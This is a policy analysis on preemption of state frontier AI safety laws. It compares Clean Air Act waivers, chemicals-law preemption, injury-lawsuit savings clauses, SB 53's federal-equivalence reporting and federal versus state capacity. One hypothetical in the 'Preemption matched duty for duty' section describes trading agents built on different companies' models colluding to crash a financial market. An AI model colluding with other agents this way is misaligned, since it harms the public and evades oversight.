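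Under the Clean Air Act, states generally may not set emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the EPA for a waiver. The agency must grant it unless it finds one of the following:

- California acted arbitrarily in deciding that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones.
- California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions."
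- The standards are inconsistent with the Act's rules on matters such as how much time manufacturers get to comply.

California first judges whether its rules are strict enough, and the EPA reviews that judgment. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the industry learned it could manage two but not more.

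The same arrangement for AI would let one state test stricter rules while limiting how many sets of rules a developer has to follow. California is the obvious candidate, because most of the leading developers are there and it legislated first. But it would have trouble meeting the second condition, because a stolen model could harm people in Texas just as easily, whereas California's smog in the 1960s was unusually bad. California could answer that having developers' buildings, staff and servers in the state creates special local risks. A drafter who wanted the waiver to work would do better to leave that condition out.

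Waivers also depend on the federal officials who grant them. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. It withdrew parts of a later waiver in 2019 and restored them in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed three congressional resolutions canceling waivers for newer California rules on cars and trucks, and California sued. A waiver system therefore gives states little protection from a later administration that opposes their rules.

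Under the chemicals law, the EPA can deny one type of state waiver but can't block it by leaving the application unanswered. When a state applies for an exemption from the pause on new restrictions, the EPA has 110 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the waiver takes effect automatically ten days later and lasts until the agency publishes its risk evaluation. Nobody can challenge the automatic approval in court.

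### Preemption matched duty for duty

A federal list of hazards will become outdated as models improve. Suppose Commerce writes rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and researchers later find that trading agents built on different companies' models can collude to crash a financial market. If Congress had barred all state laws on AI "development," New York could not require developers to test for such collusion, even though Commerce had never considered the risk.

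Congress can keep oversight in force by displacing only the state duties that its own law replaces. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, an EPA restriction displaces state restrictions only for the hazards and uses that the agency's action covers. States may not require companies to develop information that would probably duplicate what the EPA has ordered, but they can impose reporting duties that no federal law imposes. The same rule for AI would keep California's incident-reporting requirement in force until a federal agency required the same reports.

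Under the chemicals law, an EPA finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk also displaces state restrictions, but the agency must complete an evaluation of the chemical first. This answers much of the argument that some activities are best left unregulated. A similar clause for AI would let the Commerce Department conclude that a hazard needs no rule, but only after publishing its reasons.

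In Bullock's example of close matching, Congress would enact whistleblower protections and transparency rules for frontier developers and preempt only state whistleblower and transparency laws on the same subject. A broader federal framework could justify broader preemption. The main drawback is litigation over the boundaries, since developers and states will dispute whether the agency's evaluation covered a particular hazard.

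### Keeping injury lawsuits

Lawsuits can address hazards that no legislature foresaw, because a judge can apply the ordinary duty of reasonable care to a new danger. The vehicle safety statute preserves common-law liability, but Honda still won in *Geier*, so a short savings clause may not be enough. The 2016 chemicals law more explicitly preserves claims for personal injury, wrongful death and property damage, including those based on negligence, strict liability, products liability and failure to warn. It also provides that the EPA's rules and assessments do not by themselves decide a lawsuit for either side.

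If an AI bill included a clause like that, a developer could show a jury that it had followed a federal framework, but compliance would not end the case. The drawback is that juries in different states may disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and a large verdict can change how a company trains a model for everyone.

### SB 53's provision for equivalent federal reporting

California's SB 53 uses one of these designs. It lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports in place of its own. The state's emergency services office must revoke that approval if the standard no longer qualifies, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

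Suppose Commerce required reports within 72 hours, California accepted that rule, and a later administration extended the deadline to 60 days. The office would have to revoke its approval, and developers would again owe California a report within 15 days. This design revives the state requirement without an act of Congress, and it spares developers a duplicate report as long as the federal rule is good enough.

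The provision covers only incident reports, and California could not use it at all if Congress barred the state from enforcing SB 53. A developer that relies on the federal standard remains in compliance until California formally revokes its approval of that standard, so a slow state office could also leave a gap in oversight. The federal standard does not have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state could lose direct access to the information.

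### Step-by-step preemption or one national ceiling

These designs assume that Congress will want to revisit the division of power. Bullock argues that the United States has always divided authority over important new technologies this way. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, and at first cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave federal regulators control of interstate transmission and wholesale sales in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. States and cities still license electricians and decide how deep to bury power lines.

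Similarly, a few years after the first airplane, nobody could have sensibly decided who should regulate airport noise, because jet engines and busy modern airports did not exist yet. Courts, legislatures and federal agencies worked out the answer as the problem grew.

Bullock concludes that Congress should preempt narrow kinds of state law that it understands, after it has some idea of its own policy. A broad early ban on state laws would stop Congress from learning which ones are helpful or obstructive. Bullock accepts that the narrower approach may let some bad state laws take effect, but thinks those laws would strengthen the case for preempting them. Colorado's experience gives this view some support. Its original AI act drew heavy criticism, and the state replaced it before it took effect, though federal pressure may have contributed.

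Electricity regulation, however, took about fifty years to reach the 1935 settlement, while AI developers release stronger models every few months. A process that slow could leave harmful state rules or serious federal gaps in place for too long. Bullock's short expiry dates partly address this problem, but they work only if Congress returns to the subject.

Supporters of a single ceiling want a more permanent answer. President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A ceiling lets a company design its compliance program once, knowing that no state will add to it. Even the Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two*, which generally favors keeping state authority, accepts that uniformity sometimes justifies preemption,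 such as when physical requirements clash or rules destroy economies of scale, but it describes such cases as rare.

In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by roughly $600 billion by 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which the association counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is of very little use for estimating what a company would save by no longer having to send incident reports to California.

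Buzbee (2007) argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that regulatory floors and ceilings are not equivalent choices. A floor lets other officials and courts act if the federal rule turns out to be wrong, while a ceiling, which Buzbee calls a "unitary federal choice," stops them. That is dangerous because regulators often act on poor or outdated information, give in to the companies they regulate, or fail to revisit old decisions. Buzbee doubts that any theory of regulation justifies trusting one institution to decide once for everyone.

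The case for a federal ceiling on state frontier AI rules is strongest where a rule would change the model itself, because a developer cannot train a separate model for each state. Two states that required incompatible training methods would create the kind of clash the Center for Progressive Reform describes. The case is weak for rules that require reports and published frameworks, because a developer can send a second report with little extra work and a single regulator's mistakes could do great harm.

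### Federal capacity and state responsiveness

Federal officials can test a model against classified intelligence about biological weapons or foreign hackers, which few state employees are cleared to see. They can also issue one order that clearly applies nationwide, whereas a California order might not apply in Texas.

Federal agencies also have far more technical staff than states do. Bullock illustrates why this matters with Illinois's audit requirement. The Illinois law does not explicitly let any agency write detailed audit rules and relies on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards." Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of those who approve everything. Bullock considers the Illinois provisions well designed but doubts that the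 state can run such a system for technology companies based elsewhere.

Capacity is useful only if officials use it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department would run most of the proposed programs, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The White House has recently moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force set a December 31, 2026 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. But no federal statute requires those audits, so a later president could abandon them.

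Three states enacted frontier safety statutes in less than ten months, while Congress enacted none. California also sued OpenAI within four months of the Hugging Face hack.

However, states can be slow to correct their laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law is hard to update and that federal agencies should have the power to set and enforce standards. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's technology department may advise legislators on changing which companies SB 53 covers. The department cannot make that change itself, so legislators would have to pass another statute to close a gap like the one the OpenAI hack exposed.

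Federal officials are better placed to test models, handle classified information and license auditors, while states can easily receive incident reports, enforce the federal rules in court and legislate when the federal government is slow. A federal floor with duty-by-duty triggers would let each do the work it is suited to. A federal ceiling would make all oversight depend on one federal department being willing and able to act, and developers would need much stronger evidence of harm from state reporting duties to justify that risk.
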